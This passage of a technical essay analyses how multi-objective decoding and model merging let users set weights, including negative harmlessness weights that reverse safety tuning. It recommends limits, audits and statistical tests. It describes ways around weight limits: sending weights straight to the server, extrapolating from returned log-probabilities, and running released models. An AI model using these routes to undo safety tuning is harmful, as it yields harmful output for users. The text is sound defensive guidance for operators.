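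A merged model with a strongly negative weight is therefore more likely to break than to give usable harmful answers. This conclusion doesn't extend to (2, −1), where the merged text was readable. Shi and colleagues give harmlessness scores only for MOD, so their results don't show how harmful that text was.

MOD leaves each model's parameters unchanged, whereas merging can move them far from any that training has produced. Suppose, as a simple case, that both tuning runs moved the parameters equally far from the reference model, in orthogonal directions. The merged model is then √(w₁² + w₂²) times as far from the reference model as either tuned model is.

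| Weights | Distance from the reference model |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 2.2 |
| (3, −2) | 3.6 |
| (5, −4) | 6.4 |

The collapse began between 2.2 and 3.6 on this scale. The threshold will differ for other models because it depends on how far tuning moved their parameters.

A merged model can still work when some of its coefficients are negative. *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes Bone Soup, a method that uses negative coefficients deliberately. Its starting models are each tuned on a mixture of rewards, so it solves a set of linear equations to find the coefficients that match a user's weights. For example, suppose one model was trained with reward weights of (0.8, 0.2) and another with (0.2, 0.8). To reach (1, 0), the first model needs a coefficient of about 1.33 and the second about −0.33.

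The negative coefficient here only cancels the harmlessness that training had mixed into the first model, and the user's weight on harmlessness is zero. Because a negative coefficient on a model does not always mean a negative weight on harmlessness, anyone inspecting a merged system should work out what its coefficients mean for each objective.

### An accidental reversal in 2019

Researchers at OpenAI had already reversed a reward by mistake. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training a version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive tone. People chose the happiest of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. A code change then flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the continuations people would have liked least.

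The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even for innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest giving every rater a way to stop the training, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line.

Ziegler and colleagues remark that a flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text. In this case the text stayed fluent because the same bug had also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their training formula suggests how two errors could have this effect. Training maximises a total for each response:

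total = reward − beta × log(tuned(y) / reference(y))

Flipping the sign of the whole total would reverse the penalty as well as the reward. The model would then earn a bonus for moving away from the reference model, and its text would turn to gibberish. If the bug separately flipped the penalty's own sign, the two changes cancelled out for the penalty and left only the reward reversed:

total = −reward − beta × log(tuned(y) / reference(y))

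The paper does not go through these steps, but it confirms that training optimised for negative text while still favouring natural language. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a different experiment, the model produced strings of repeated and unrelated words.

MOD's text stays fluent for a similar reason. The reference model remains in the product and assigns higher probability to natural language. Larger weights can overcome its effect, which may be why the writing deteriorated at (5, −4).

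The 2019 accident shows that training on a reversed reward can produce fluent text of the worst kind that people had been told to look for. It is weaker evidence that a model tuned for harmlessness has also learned the opposite behavior. The reversed reward guided the 2019 training, so the model could try out continuations and learn which ones scored best. MOD has no such training and relies on a model trained to be harmless.

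The 2019 model wrote explicit text after innocent passages, which suggests that a negative harmlessness weight might also spoil the answers to ordinary questions, which make up most of what a public system receives. Shi and colleagues did not measure this, as the prompts in their MOD test came from a dataset about safety.

### How reliable the scores are

The harmlessness judge is closely related to the models it scored. According to PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, the page that accompanies the judge, its developers tuned it from LLaMA and Alpaca on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Shi and colleagues tuned their models from Alpaca on a 10,000-example subset of the same data. If the judge and the harmless model learned the same shortcut, reversing the harmless model would lower the score even where people saw no extra harm.

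There is some reason to worry about shortcuts. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the training method behind this type of judge can make it treat benign responses as harmful, and shows two safe responses that the Safe RLHF cost model classed as unsafe. The paper promotes a rival cost model, and two examples do not show how common such errors are. A second judge trained on different data, and human ratings of a sample of responses, would show much more reliably how far the output actually changed.

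With 200 prompts, the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance, and Shi and colleagues give no margins of error. If the change in score from one setting to the next varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.35. The first fall, of 3.70, would then be far too large to be noise, but the fall of 0.31 between (3, −2) and (4, −3) could be.

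The choice of prompts also affects the starting score. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) ran Alpaca-7B on three sets of prompts and found that its responses were, on average, unsafe for one set, safe for another and close to the boundary for the third. The helpful model's score of −8.26 is therefore specific to these 200 prompts, and the same model might score much better on a milder set.

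### What the result implies for newer models

Alpaca-7B is an old and weakly protected model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) observes that developers now treat safety as a central aim of instruction tuning in every model family. A newer reference model would probably refuse more of the test prompts from the start. Further tuning for harmlessness might then change it very little, leaving little for a negative weight to reverse. But if the tuning opened a wide gap between the harmless model and the others, there would be more to reverse. *Emulated Disalignment* (2024) reports that models tuned more strongly for safety became more harmful when the tuning was reversed.

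A brief search found no repeat of the MOD test on models from 2025 or 2026. Recent studies of the same trade-off have mostly used ordinary mixtures. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) tested eleven pairs of weights between zero and one, and thirteen sets of weights for three objectives. Lee and colleagues, who also used BeaverTails, wrote the weights into the prompt as percentages, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. A negative weight would have no defined effect in their method, as in PARM.

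The main reason to take negative weights seriously on a current model is therefore the formula, which does not depend on a model's age. In the experiment, the effect was large and easy to produce, but the experiment used one old model, and the size of the effect on a current model is unknown. An operator whose system combines separately tuned models can make a first estimate by measuring how often each one complies with harmful requests.

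In a short impact statement, Shi and colleagues warn that their method could lead language models to produce harmful, offensive or privacy-infringing content, and they point to their own examples with negative weights. They add that this is "not directly related to our research", because their main concern is a general algorithm with theoretical guarantees. That is hard to accept, because they present negative weights as an advantage over parameter merging and tell readers that they can get harmful behaviour without tuning an unsafe model. They propose no limit on the weights.

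## Choosing limits on the weights

Anyone who runs a system like MOD can leave the weights unlimited or restrict them in one of five main ways. The table compares these options on the harmful request from the worked example, which the helpful model complies with 30% of the time and the harmless model 1% of the time.

| Limit | Lowest harmlessness weight | Highest chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
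| None | No minimum | Approaches 100% |
| Each weight between 0 and 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Simplex | 0 | 30% |
| Simplex with a harmlessness floor of 0.56 | 0.56 | 5% |
| Weights add up to 1, and their absolute values to at most 1.5 | −0.25 | 52% |
| Three presets: (0.75, 0.25), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 14% |

These figures are for two objectives and a single choice between complying and refusing. With more objectives or more possible responses, some of the limits protect much less than the table shows.

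### What each limit rules out

Without limits on the weights, users can choose any setting, including those that reverse the harmlessness objective and those, such as (1, −1), that produce gibberish. This can suit a research group that sets its own weights and reads the output. On a public service, it lets every user choose the settings that produced harmful text in the MOD experiment.

Keeping each weight between zero and one rules out negative weights on the objectives, but still allows extrapolation if the weights add up to more than one. In the general formula from Hamidieh and colleagues, the reference model's weight is one minus the sum of the others. If a user gives helpfulness, humour and detail a weight of one each, the reference model's weight is −2. Suppose each of these three models complies with a harmful request 30% of the time and the reference model 10% of the time. The combination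 then complies 86% of the time, even though every weight the user chose was within the limit. MOD's shorter formula fails when every weight is zero, because all tokens then get the same score and the output is random. In the table's single choice between complying and refusing, the chance of complying would be 50%.

Also requiring the weights to add up to one restricts them to the simplex, which removes both problems. Users can no longer strengthen an aligned model by extrapolation or penalise a quality such as verbosity, but they keep a lot of useful control. For example, Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for programming with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality.

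| Weights (programming, safety, quality) | Programming | School mathematics | Varied reasoning tasks | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 41.7 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| (0.75, 0.1, 0.15) | 45.1 | 44 | 53.0 | 0.58 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |

With a safety weight of only 0.1, the mixture produced much less toxic text than the programming model and did better on all three of the other tests.

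An operator must also decide what happens when a user requests weights outside the simplex. Software that moves each weight to the nearest permitted value turns (2, −1) into (1, 0), which is the least safe setting allowed. Rejecting the request and explaining why is better, because the user then has to choose a permitted setting deliberately.

A minimum harmlessness weight excludes (1, 0) and the settings near it, but a high minimum also excludes useful settings. A minimum of 0.56 on the safety model would have ruled out every row of the table except the one for the safety model alone.

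The floor on the harmlessness weight must be combined with a ban on negative weights for the other objectives. Suppose a third model, tuned for brevity, complies with the harmful request 5% of the time. Weights of 2.44 on helpfulness, 0.56 on harmlessness and −2 on brevity add up to one and meet the floor, but the combination complies 78% of the time. Giving a negative weight to any model that usually refuses makes refusal less likely, whatever objective that model was tuned for.

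A cap on the sum of absolute weights limits how far users can extrapolate in any direction. If the weights add up to one and the cap is S, the negative weights can total at most (S − 1) / 2. A cap of 1 restricts the weights to the simplex, and a cap of 1.5 allows a harmlessness weight as low as −0.25. The cap also limits how much errors can grow. With the earlier error of 0.5 per model, the largest factor is 2.1 at a cap of 1.5, compared with 1.6 on the simplex and 4.5 at (2, −1).

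The main advantage of this limit is that it allows mild extrapolation of an aligned model. But it treats weights of 1.25 on the aligned model and −0.25 on the reference model the same as the reverse, so it can't distinguish strengthening alignment from weakening it. Where the decoder uses the general formula, the limit should include the reference model's weight. Weights of (2, 0) then count as 3, because the reference model's weight of −1 adds 1 to the total.

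Presets reduce the choice to a short list, so the operator can test every setting. Testing the whole simplex is impossible, and even a coarse grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Presets give users less fine control, but they can safely include an extrapolated setting if tests support it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used a single preset for a model that takes target scores from 0 to 4 as input. They set the targets to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and to 2 for complexity and verbosity, after finding that this gave better answers than setting all five to 4.

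### The case for staying on the simplex

The simplex is a sensible default for a public service. It prevents users from directly reversing the harmlessness objective with a negative weight, and it keeps the sum of absolute weights at one, so combining the models does not amplify their errors. The proof of MOD's error bound also holds only on the simplex.

Keeping the weights on the simplex also makes safety more predictable. When a reply is a single choice between complying and refusing, no mixture complies more often than the most compliant model, so testing the models separately gives an upper limit for every mixture. In this case, making the harmless model safer can only make mixtures safer, whereas outside the simplex it can make them less safe.

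Models that take the weights as an input, such as PARM and UniARM, need a limit for a further reason. Training does not define how they should respond to weights outside the range it used, so the weights should stay within that range, which is not always the simplex. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trained a model on weights whose squares add up to one. For each prompt, they drew a set of weights, generated several responses, and trained the model on the response with the highest weighted reward. In their example, weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity specify helpful but short answers. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) are on the simplex but outside this model's range, because their squares add up to 0.5.

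Values that are acceptable separately may not work together. Wang, Lin and colleagues warn that models trained to hit target scores, including the kind used with HelpSteer2, may respond unpredictably when no answer could meet all the targets. Their example is a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that is both extremely helpful and extremely short.

Finally, the software only has to compare a few numbers before generation starts, and users cannot skip the check if the provider runs the models. The results for programming, mathematics and reasoning suggest that most users would lose little. Together, these reasons justify refusing weights outside the simplex unless somebody has a specific use for them, but they do not show that every weight on the simplex is safe.

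### How high a floor has to be

Restricting the weights to the simplex still allows (1, 0), which gave harmful answers in the MOD experiment. An operator who wants to keep harmful compliance below a chosen rate therefore also needs a minimum for the second weight.

With two models, the log-odds rule gives the minimum directly:

minimum harmlessness weight = (log-odds of helpful model − log-odds of chosen rate) / (log-odds of helpful model − log-odds of harmless model)

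For the worked example and a chosen rate of 5%, whose log-odds are −2.94, this is (−0.85 + 2.94) / (−0.85 + 4.60), or about 0.56. The helpfulness weight can then be at most 0.44.

The answer changes with every prompt, as these invented rates show.

| Helpful model complies | Harmless model complies | Harmlessness weight needed to stay below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 0 |
| 30% | 1% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 4% | 0.95 |
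| 90% | 10% | Impossible on the simplex |

With a floor of 0.56, the mixture would comply with the third request 24% of the time. Even the harmless model alone complies too often with the request in the last row, so no floor can help there. A single floor for all prompts is a compromise, and setting it from average compliance rates will leave some requests poorly protected.

A high floor also increases refusals of innocent questions. Suppose the helpful model refuses an innocent question 1% of the time and the harmless model refuses it 30% of the time. With a floor of 0.56, even the user who wants the least caution gets a refusal 7.6% of the time.

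Improving the harmless model eases this conflict. If it complied with the harmful request in the second row 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, the floor could fall from 0.56 to 0.35, giving users more freedom for the same level of protection. Users would gain little from the lower floor if the improvement came from refusing more innocent questions. Each floor is specific to one pair of models, so the operator has to recalculate it after retraining either one.

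Some training methods protect a neglected objective without setting a minimum weight, but a user's weights can remove that protection. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* describes a method that corrects each training step to give the losing objective more influence when objectives conflict. To respect the user's priorities, the method caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for it. If the correction would give harmlessness a share of 0.7 but the user's weight is 0.1, the share becomes 0.1, and if the weight is zero, the share is zero. A developer who wants harmlessness to always have some influence must therefore also set a minimum for the user's weight.

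### Mixtures that are worse than either model

The upper limit on compliance holds when there are only two possible outcomes. With three, a mixture on the simplex can be more harmful than both of its models. Take the question about stripping paint from a window frame, with these invented probabilities:

| Response | Helpful model | Harmless model | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 90% | 1% | 34% |
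| Refusal | 1% | 90% | 34% |
| Instructions with a hazardous shortcut | 9% | 9% | 32% |

MOD multiplies the square roots of the two probabilities. The plain instructions and the refusal each score about 0.095, because each model gives the other's most likely response a very low probability. The shortcut stays at 0.09. The three scores add up to only 0.28, so rescaling them to sum to one raises the shortcut from 9% to 32%.

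The increase grows as the models disagree more about the other responses. If each gave the other's favourite 0.1% instead of 1%, with the difference going to its own favourite, the shortcut would reach 60%. If both models gave the shortcut 10% and their own favourite 89%, a greedy decoder would always choose the shortcut from the mixture, though it would never choose it from either model alone.

A floor on the harmlessness weight does little to suppress the harmful shortcut in the table, which still has a probability of 31% at a weight of 0.56 and 13% at 0.9. Both models give the shortcut appreciable probability, so the solution is to make it less likely in at least one of them.

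Some evidence suggests that real mixtures can be worse than every model they combine. In the test with three models, equal weights gave a programming score of 22.0, while the lowest score of any single model was 26.2. Shi and colleagues do not explain the drop, and it may have a different cause. Toxicity showed no such effect, but the three mixtures they tested are too few to rule it out for other prompts.

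An operator could avoid the problem by choosing one model at random for each request, with probabilities equal to the weights. The shortcut would then stay at 9%. But in the worked example, choosing equally between models that comply 30% and 1% of the time would give a compliance rate of 15.5%, compared with 6.2% for MOD. Users would also get one model's answer rather than a compromise between the two.

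### Objectives that work against harmlessness

Limits on the weights work only if the objectives themselves are acceptable. If somebody adds an objective that rewards whatever harmlessness penalises, a positive weight on it has the same effect as a negative weight on harmlessness. The same equivalence between a direction and its opposite came up earlier with LoRe.

The simplex still limits the strength of such a reversal. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and the harmless model 1%. A model perfectly tuned for the opposite reward, with the same beta, would comply 55% of the time, even if the user gave it all the weight. Without the simplex, the user could raise that rate by increasing the weight beyond 1. But a developer could also raise it without changing any weight, by tuning the opposing model with a smaller beta.

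Few providers would knowingly add such an objective. A more common problem is that an ordinary objective partly conflicts with harmlessness. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score responses from Phi-2, a small language model, for helpfulness and harmlessness. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.51 on one dataset and −0.61 on another, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

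A simple calculation shows what this could mean for the weights. Suppose the two rewards are on the same scale and follow a joint normal distribution across the reference model's responses. Tuning on the weighted sum then changes average harmlessness in proportion to:

harmlessness weight + correlation × helpfulness weight

If helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of −0.51, a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness lowers harmlessness as much as a weight of −0.51 on harmlessness alone. When the two weights sum to 1, harmlessness needs a weight of at least 0.34 to stay at the reference model's level, or 0.38 if the correlation is −0.61. A user can therefore make the output more harmful than the reference model's with positive weights on both objectives.

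These thresholds are rough. Real rewards may not follow a normal distribution, and the correlations cover responses to many prompts, so they may partly reflect differences between prompts. Still, the disagreement between Lee and colleagues' two reward models is consistent with the thresholds.

A system can correct for such overlaps, but the weights it applies will then differ from the ones the user requested. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, control several values by adding a direction for each one to a model's internal activations. If two directions have an overlap of 0.7, a request for the first value alone also moves the second by 0.7. Their correction solves a set of linear equations to find coefficients that cancel the side effect. For a request of (1, 0), these are about 1.96 and −1.37:

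- first value: 1.96 + 0.7 × (−1.37) = 1
- second value: 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0

The negative coefficient here keeps the second value steady. If the directions partly opposed each other, with an overlap of −0.5, the coefficients would be about 1.33 and 0.67. A user who asked only for helpfulness would get a positive coefficient on harmlessness, which would keep harmlessness from falling. An operator who rejected all negative coefficients would disable the correction in the first case, but limiting the user's request would not.

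In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 200 questions about climate, the correction mostly reduced side effects on values other than the requested one. With the correction, judges found that steered answers emphasized the requested value more than unsteered answers did 56.8% of the time, compared with 55.2% without it. They found more emphasis on the other values 42.9% of the time, compared with 49.4% without it. The four values tested included accuracy and social justice but not harmlessness, so the correction's effect on safety is unknown.

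### Good uses of negative weights

The main argument against a blanket ban is that some qualities deserve a penalty. Verbosity is the clearest example. The reward models in HelpSteer2 score a response on five qualities, and Wang, Dong and colleagues searched for the best way to combine the scores when choosing the better of two responses. For their 70-billion-parameter model they used these weights:

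| Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.4 |

The 340-billion-parameter reward model in HelpSteer2 had a verbosity weight of −0.33. It chose the better response 92.0% of the time on RewardBench, the best result on the leaderboard in June 2024. A penalty makes sense because reward models can give longer responses higher scores even when they are no better. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), which also describes this model, mentions a weighted sum and refers readers to HelpSteer2 for details, so an operator who read only that description would not learn that one weight was negative.

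Dividing the weights in the table by their sum gives verbosity a weight of about −0.20, and the absolute values then add up to 1.39. A cap of 1.5 on that total would allow this combination, but the simplex would not because it excludes negative weights.

These weights are used to score finished responses, which is less risky than steering a model while it writes. When Wang, Dong and colleagues used the scores to train language models, they kept the weights on helpfulness, correctness and coherence and left out verbosity. Answers averaged about 1,500 characters both before and after training, so the training didn't need a length penalty to keep answers from getting longer.

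Other systems do need a length penalty. *ATLAS* (2026) trains a model to reason about images, and removing its length penalty made the output 43.8% longer without improving accuracy. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the length from the score of each step in a mathematical argument. But *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a model that had learned to give short, incomplete answers, so its developers had to encourage longer ones. The right sign for the verbosity weight depends on whether the model already writes too much or too little.

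A penalty on verbosity can also remove content that people want. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that the 340-billion-parameter reward model had difficulty separating correctness from other factors in mathematics and programming. A strong penalty could therefore discourage long correct answers. It could also discourage warnings, since safety advice usually makes instructions longer.

Several methods use subtraction internally to strengthen a desirable quality. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) tunes one model for a quality and another against it, then subtracts the second model's parameters from the first's. This consistently worked better than the first model alone. Similarly, for each objective, Fu and colleagues write one prompt that encourages it and one that discourages it, then favour tokens that are more likely under the first than the second. Used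 on one objective at a time, the method raised Phi-2's average reward for helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.45 to 0.78 on one dataset. It also excludes tokens that are improbable under the encouraging prompt, which guards against the odd tokens that subtraction can promote.

In both methods, users can set weights on the simplex while the software subtracts a term internally. Banning negative numbers throughout the code would break the methods without making them safer. The operator needs to prevent users from swapping the encouraging and discouraging terms.

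### Setting limits for each objective

The limits should differ by objective, because a negative weight can be useful for one objective and dangerous for another. The weight on harmlessness needs a minimum above zero. The weight on verbosity can range slightly above or below zero, once the developers have checked that shorter answers keep important warnings. A model tuned on toxic text should have a weight of zero or less, since a positive weight would be harmful.

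These ranges affect one another, so the operator cannot set them separately. Suppose a harmlessness floor of 0.56 keeps compliance just below 5%, and a user then gives verbosity a weight of −0.1. The helpfulness weight can then rise to 0.54. If the verbose model complies with the harmful request 10% of the time, the combination complies 5.7% of the time, over the 5% limit. The operator can raise the floor slightly or lower the helpfulness weight's permitted maximum by 0.1. Either way, the operator has to check the whole combination.

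Developers can often avoid negative weights by tuning a separate model for brevity. Users can then ask for short answers with a positive weight, and the operator can keep the weights on the simplex, which protects against growing errors. This requires another training run and, in MOD, running another model for every token. The extra computation is probably worthwhile for a quality that many users want to reduce, but a tested preset with a small negative weight takes less computation and suits rare requests.

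The limits can also depend on who sets the weights. A provider might offer presets to the public, a range with a floor to business customers, and extrapolated weights only to its own researchers. A business customer that gives its users the controls should not be able to offer them a wider range than it received.

### Who can remove the limit

A limit binds only people who do not control the software that applies it. If a provider runs the models and checks the weights on its own servers, users have to accept the limit. If the check is in an app or web page that sends the weights to a server, a user can bypass it by sending different weights, so the server must repeat the check on the final weights the decoder will apply.

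Users can get around even a server-side limit if the provider returns the probability of every token. They can use the log-probabilities at two permitted settings to calculate those at any other setting on the line through them, including settings outside the simplex. A provider that offers adjustable weights should therefore avoid returning full token probabilities, or treat the limit as guidance for honest users.

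Once a developer has released the separate models, anyone who can run them can change the weights or delete the check, even if the licence forbids it. The models can differ in size. Shi and colleagues point out that their framework also covers proxy-tuning, which adjusts a larger model using the difference between the tuned and untuned versions of a small one. Withholding the larger tuned model may therefore offer little protection if a suitable small pair is public. When developers release models, their choice of which ones to publish together matters more than any limit in the accompanying code.

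## Testing the limits and adding other safeguards

A limit on the weights is useful only if the software enforces it and the settings it permits are safe. A provider or an outside auditor can test both. If one permitted setting is harmful, the provider can narrow the range. If the harm appears at every setting, the system needs a safeguard that works independently of the weights.

### Checking that the software enforces the limit

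The auditor should send requests directly to the server that runs the models, since an app may block values that the server would accept. The auditor can then tell whether the check works from a log of the final weights the decoder used. The table lists test requests for a system that divides the weights by their sum and has a harmlessness floor of 0.3.

| Weights sent (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Weights after division | Correct response |
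|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | Accept |
| (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | Reject |
| (1, −0.5) | (2, −1) | Reject |
| (1, no value) | (1, 0) if the software fills in a zero | Reject |
| (0, 0) | Undefined | Reject |

The request for (3, 1) reveals a floor check that runs before the weights are normalized. Its harmlessness weight of 1 is above the floor, but the decoder would use the normalized weight, 0.25.

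An auditor without access to the logs can compare outputs at a forbidden setting and at the nearest permitted one. If greedy decoding gives identical answers to many prompts at both settings, the software is probably changing the weights without notifying the user. The auditor should also test any other control that changes the weights' effect, such as beta. If the system adjusts the weights during generation, the log has to cover every token.

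### Choosing the settings and prompts

Testing starts at the corners of the permitted range of weights. When a reply is a single choice between complying and refusing, the log-odds of complying change linearly with the weights, so the highest compliance rate always occurs at a corner. With helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as the objectives, and a minimum harmlessness weight of 0.56, the corners are (0.44, 0.56, 0), (0, 0.56, 0.44) and (0, 1, 0).

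Real replies have more than two possible outcomes, so a mixture can be worse than either model, as in the paint-stripping example. The auditor therefore also needs to test settings between the corners. Lee and colleagues covered the simplex for three objectives with 13 settings, including the corners, points on the edges (where one weight is zero), and points inside.

Testing randomly chosen weights is a poor substitute for testing the limits directly. With three objectives, a uniform random draw from the simplex gives harmlessness a weight below 0.01 only about 2% of the time, and almost never gives it exactly zero, which a user can choose on the first try.

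Every setting should receive the same prompts, so that differences in the results come from the weights. The prompts should include harmful requests and ordinary questions. Ordinary questions show whether the system produces harmful text that nobody requested, and how often it refuses without good reason.

### Searching for the worst permitted weights

A method with a good average over many settings can still do badly at one of them. Lee and colleagues measured the weighted total of harmlessness and helpfulness rewards at eleven settings. They tested their own method, two kinds of parameter merging, Rewards-in-Context (which writes target scores into the prompt), and Panacea (which builds the weights into the model's layers).

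| Method | Average total | Total at the worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' method | 1.320 | 0.760 |
| Bone Soup | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.976 | 0.293 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.828 | 0.024 |
| Panacea | 0.766 | 0.315 |

Rewards-in-Context did better than Panacea on average but much worse at its worst setting.

Lee and colleagues' method searches during training for weights on which the model scores poorly. It draws weights at random from the simplex, scores the model's responses, and shifts the draws towards the weights with the lowest totals. It then trains the model on weights from the new distribution and repeats the process. Each round draws from a neighbourhood of weights, because a search that followed only the worst point would jump around as the model improved. The method did not always help, and on a summarisation task its worst total was −0.282, lower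 than Bone Soup's −0.184.

Their experiments also show why guessing the bad settings in advance is risky. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness.

The search can also run while the system writes. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged and train a network for each objective to predict the reward of the finished response. Every 16 tokens, the system samples 16 continuations. It looks for the weights on the simplex at which even the best continuation would do badly, then picks the continuation with the highest total under those weights.

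Suppose one continuation scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 for both. With equal weights, the first scores higher, 5.5 to 5. The worst-case weights put all the weight on harmlessness, so the system chooses the second.

Son and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the unmodified model's response. Their method won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for equal weights. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. The search for weights added less than 4.5% to the time per token. Sampling and scoring the continuations took far longer, and made the system about ten times slower than the unmodified model.

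Both methods search for weights that give a low weighted total, but an auditor needs the weights that make the output most harmful. Suppose responses at weights (1, 0) average 8 for helpfulness and −8 for harmlessness, and responses at (0.5, 0.5) average 5 and 1. The weighted totals are 8 and 3, so a search for low totals would move towards (0.5, 0.5) and away from the more harmful setting, (1, 0). The auditor can use the same kind of search but should minimise the harmlessness score instead of the total.

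A practical search might begin with 13 settings and 50 prompts each, then add more settings around the worst ones. At this stage, average harmlessness scores are more useful than counts of harmful answers, because a setting that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of giving none in 50 prompts.

The auditor then has to measure the worst setting again on fresh prompts, because the worst result among many is partly bad luck. If 66 settings all had a true failure rate of 2%, and each was tested on its own 200 prompts, the worst would typically show about 9 failures, or 4.5%.

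### Learned weights and updated models

If a system learns weights from users' choices, the auditor should check the final weights for every user. If reversals are as rare as in Eldagla and colleagues' data, a random sample of 20 users would miss them 77% of the time. The auditor can also create test accounts, consistently choose the less cautious response on them, and then run the usual prompts.

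Any change to a component model requires retesting the mixtures, even if the change makes that model safer on its own. Testing the new model alone can reveal problems early, but it cannot replace testing the mixtures.

### Reading the results

The auditor should score harmfulness and coherence separately, because a judge may count gibberish as safe. Suppose two settings each produce 10 harmful answers to 200 prompts. At the first setting, the other 190 answers are safe. At the second, 180 are unreadable and 10 are safe. Both settings produce harmful answers 5% of the time, but half of the readable answers at the second setting are harmful. Slightly milder weights might make the answers readable again without making them safe.

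The judge should not be a reward model that was used to train the system. When Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with new reward models, their own method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods that had used reinforcement learning. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original reward models rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

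To find out which weight causes a failure, the auditor should change one weight at a time, a control the MOD test lacked. This is impossible on the simplex, where raising one weight lowers another, but with three objectives the auditor can compare moving 0.1 from helpfulness to harmlessness with moving 0.1 from helpfulness to humour. If harm falls equally after both changes, the lower helpfulness weight is the likely cause. If it falls only after the first, the extra harmlessness weight probably made the difference.

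### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1.5%, 200 independent prompts would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound after n prompts without a failure is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3 divided by n. The table also gives the bound when one prompt fails.

| Independent prompts | Upper bound, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
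|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.49% | 2.35% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Showing that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. Even then, a service that receives 10,000 similar requests a day could produce up to 10 harmful answers a day.

Rewording the same question does not produce independent prompts. If 200 prompts are 20 questions worded ten ways each, and the system treats every wording alike, the test has only 20 independent results and the upper bound is about 14%.

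Each bound applies to only one setting. For 95% confidence that the bounds hold at all 13 settings, 200 prompts per setting with no failures give an upper bound of 2.7% on each setting's failure rate. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 5,600 prompts per setting, also with no failures.

The bounds also hold only if future requests resemble the test prompts. Someone trying to get harmful output will keep rewording a request and changing the weights, so their success rate may be much higher. The auditor should report the results of deliberate attacks separately and treat the worst result as a minimum for what a determined user could achieve.

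### Why finite weights cannot forbid an answer

If only a few settings fail, the provider can exclude them and repeat the test. Raising the harmlessness weight makes harmful answers rarer, but no finite weight can rule them out. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a version of this for an agent that must choose between completing a task and following a rule. The probability that it completes the task is:

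1 / (1 + exp(rule weight × rule stakes − task weight × task stakes))

The stakes measure how strongly each objective favours its own action. The table shows the probability of breaking the rule when the task weight is 1 and the rule stakes are 5.

| Task stakes | Rule weight 1 | Rule weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 15 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

Brennan and colleagues define a rule's "price" as the stakes at which the agent breaks the rule half the time. Doubling the rule weight doubles this threshold, but high enough stakes still overcome the rule at any weight. In their example, the agent will almost certainly share a confidential document if the request is urgent enough. Setting the task weight to zero prevents high stakes from overcoming the rule, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even when it should, and still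 sometimes breaks the rule.

Because the same weights apply in every situation, they cannot both allow trade-offs based on the stakes where that is reasonable and enforce a rule regardless of the stakes where it should be absolute.

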